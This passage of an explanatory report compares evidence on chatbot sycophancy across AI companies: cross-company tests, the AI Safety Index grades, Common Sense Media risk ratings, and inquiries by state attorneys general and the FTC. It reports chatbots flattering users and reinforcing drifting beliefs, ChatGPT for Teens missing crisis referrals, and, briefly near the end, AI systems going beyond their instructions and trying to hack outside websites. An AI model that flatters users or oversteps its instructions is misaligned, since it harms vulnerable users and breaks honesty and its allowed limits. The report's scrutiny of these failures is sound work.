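Restraint is also easier for a company that doesn't need the users it might lose. Anthropic has been becoming more popular with programmers and businesses, so losing some people who wanted Claude to take their side against a spouse probably matters less to it than it would to Character.AI. Its work to reduce flattery helps people who ask Claude for advice, whatever the motive, but it is weak evidence of what Anthropic would do if it came to depend on those people for income. It would be stronger evidence if Anthropic released a less agreeable Claude after a test showed that subscribers would leave.

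### Tests across companies

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models and published the results. Anthropic tested both companies' models for sycophancy and found it in all of them except OpenAI's o3. OpenAI's tests of Claude covered other problems, such as invented facts and attempts to get round safety rules, so only Anthropic reported on sycophancy. Its findings are more believable because they include faults in its own models.

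Cheng and colleagues found flattery in every model they studied. Spiral-Bench's first scores varied widely, but models from the same company can also differ greatly, as OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5 did. A ranking of companies therefore depends largely on which models the testers chose.

Comparisons also need caution because Kirgis and colleagues found a gap between ChatGPT's website and its developer version, and a gap like that can reverse a ranking. Suppose one company's chatbot gives 10 bad replies in 100 on its website and 19 in its developer version, while a rival's gives 14 and 12. A researcher using the developer versions would rank the rival first, although its ordinary users get worse replies. The size of this gap isn't known for Claude, Gemini or Grok. GPT-5's behaviour also reversed within two months, so comparisons need to use tests from about the same date.

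Figures from separate studies are even less comparable. Claude flattered users in 9% of the conversations that Anthropic studied, and GPT-5.4 did so in about 21% of its replies in DelusionEval, the test based on real spirals. Anthropic counted whole conversations in which ordinary users asked for advice, while DelusionEval counted single replies in some of the worst exchanges on record, and the two studies used different graders. The figures therefore don't show that Claude flatters people less than half as often as GPT-5.4.

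### What the scorecards measure

The AI Safety Index is the best-known attempt to grade AI companies side by side. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, publishes it twice a year. For the July 2026 edition, staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, partly from a questionnaire that five of them returned. Seven outside experts then graded each company in six areas, and the overall grade is the average of those six grades.

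| Company | Overall grade | Points out of 4.3 | Grade for current harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D- |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | F |

OpenAI had a C+ in the previous edition and is now 0.02 points short of one. The other four of the nine companies, Mistral from France and three from China, all scored D- or lower. Character.AI has no grade, but the lawsuits over its chatbots count against Google.

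The Index provides very little information about belief reinforcement. The most relevant area, current harms, has nine indicators. Four are sets of standard safety tests, one of which includes honesty under pressure. The others cover privacy, watermarks, protection against people who remove safeguards, military use, and the company's record on serious incidents. None of the descriptions mentions long conversations with a user whose beliefs are drifting. Reviewers can weigh the indicators as they like, but with equal weights the incident record would make up one fifty-fourth of the overall grade, and a company that went from the worst possible record to an A on incidents would raise its overall grade by 0.07 points.

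The incident record also mixes very different harms. OpenAI's entries include Adam Raine's death and an alleged poisoner's questions about drugs, while Anthropic's include a Chinese espionage campaign that used Claude. For Meta, one reviewer cited a case in which a New Mexico jury ordered the company to pay $375 million for misleading people about the safety of its platforms. Meta had asked the judge to keep chatbots out of that trial, so the award is a poor measure of how its chatbots behave.

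The Institute acknowledges that its reliance on standard tests and known incidents "likely understates the true scope of harm", and lists psychosis associated with AI among the harms it misses. One reviewer said that in such cases alignment, the effort to make models do what people want, is arguably working "too well". By this reasoning, a company could improve its grade by making its model more obedient, while making the problem worse.

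In January 2026, the watchdog group Common Sense Media tested Grok's app, website and X account, and rated the risk "Unacceptable" in its *AI Risk Assessment* (2026). In October it gave OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens the same rating after running more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch, according to IPM's *ChatGPT for Teens rated unacceptable risk* (2026). ChatGPT failed to refer a teenager to crisis services in more than a quarter of the cases where it should have.

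The testers also set up more than a dozen new teenage accounts, linked them to parents' accounts, and wrote openly about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders. No parent account got a warning in sessions of up to an hour. OpenAI replied that warnings start only three hours after a parent links the accounts. Common Sense Media said this applied to only some of its accounts. In other tests, it received four warnings, all from accounts with longer histories.

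These results are closer to what users experience than anything in the Index, but Grok and ChatGPT for Teens got the same label for quite different failings, so a parent can't tell from the label which is safer. The reported findings on ChatGPT also concern crises that a teenager states openly, whereas a test of belief reinforcement would have to follow a user who never mentions suicide but grows more certain each day that he has been chosen for something.

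### Attorneys general and the Federal Trade Commission

In December 2025, 42 state attorneys general wrote to the makers of the main chatbots about "sycophantic and delusional" replies. ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses* lists Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Perplexity, Character.AI and Replika among the recipients. The attorneys general cited at least six deaths and asked for policies and staff training on overly agreeable chatbots, more safety testing, procedures for recalling a faulty model, and a separation between the people who maximise revenue and those who decide whether a model is safe. The last demand bears directly on OpenAI's April 2025 decision, in which the company gave more weight to a gain in daily use than to its testers' doubts.

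The states asked for commitments by 16 January 2026. OpenAI said it shared their concerns, Perplexity said it led the industry in accuracy, and Microsoft, Google and Meta declined to comment. Florida and West Virginia, whose attorneys general were in the coalition, both sued OpenAI later in 2026. A company can reply to a letter without changing anything, so an organisation chart showing the separation the states asked for would be more informative evidence.

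The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, had begun its own inquiry that September. It ordered Alphabet (Google's owner), Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they make money from engagement, how they develop and approve characters, and what they do to limit harm to children (FTC, 2025). This could produce the best comparison available, because seven companies would be answering the same questions at the same time. But the study has no specific law enforcement purpose and leaves out Anthropic and Microsoft, and the FTC doesn't appear to have published any findings yet.

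On 30 September 2026 the FTC confirmed a separate investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies over risks to consumers (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*). It gave no details and hasn't said whether it has found any violations. The news followed reports of AI systems going beyond their instructions and trying to hack outside websites, so the investigation may have little to do with flattery.
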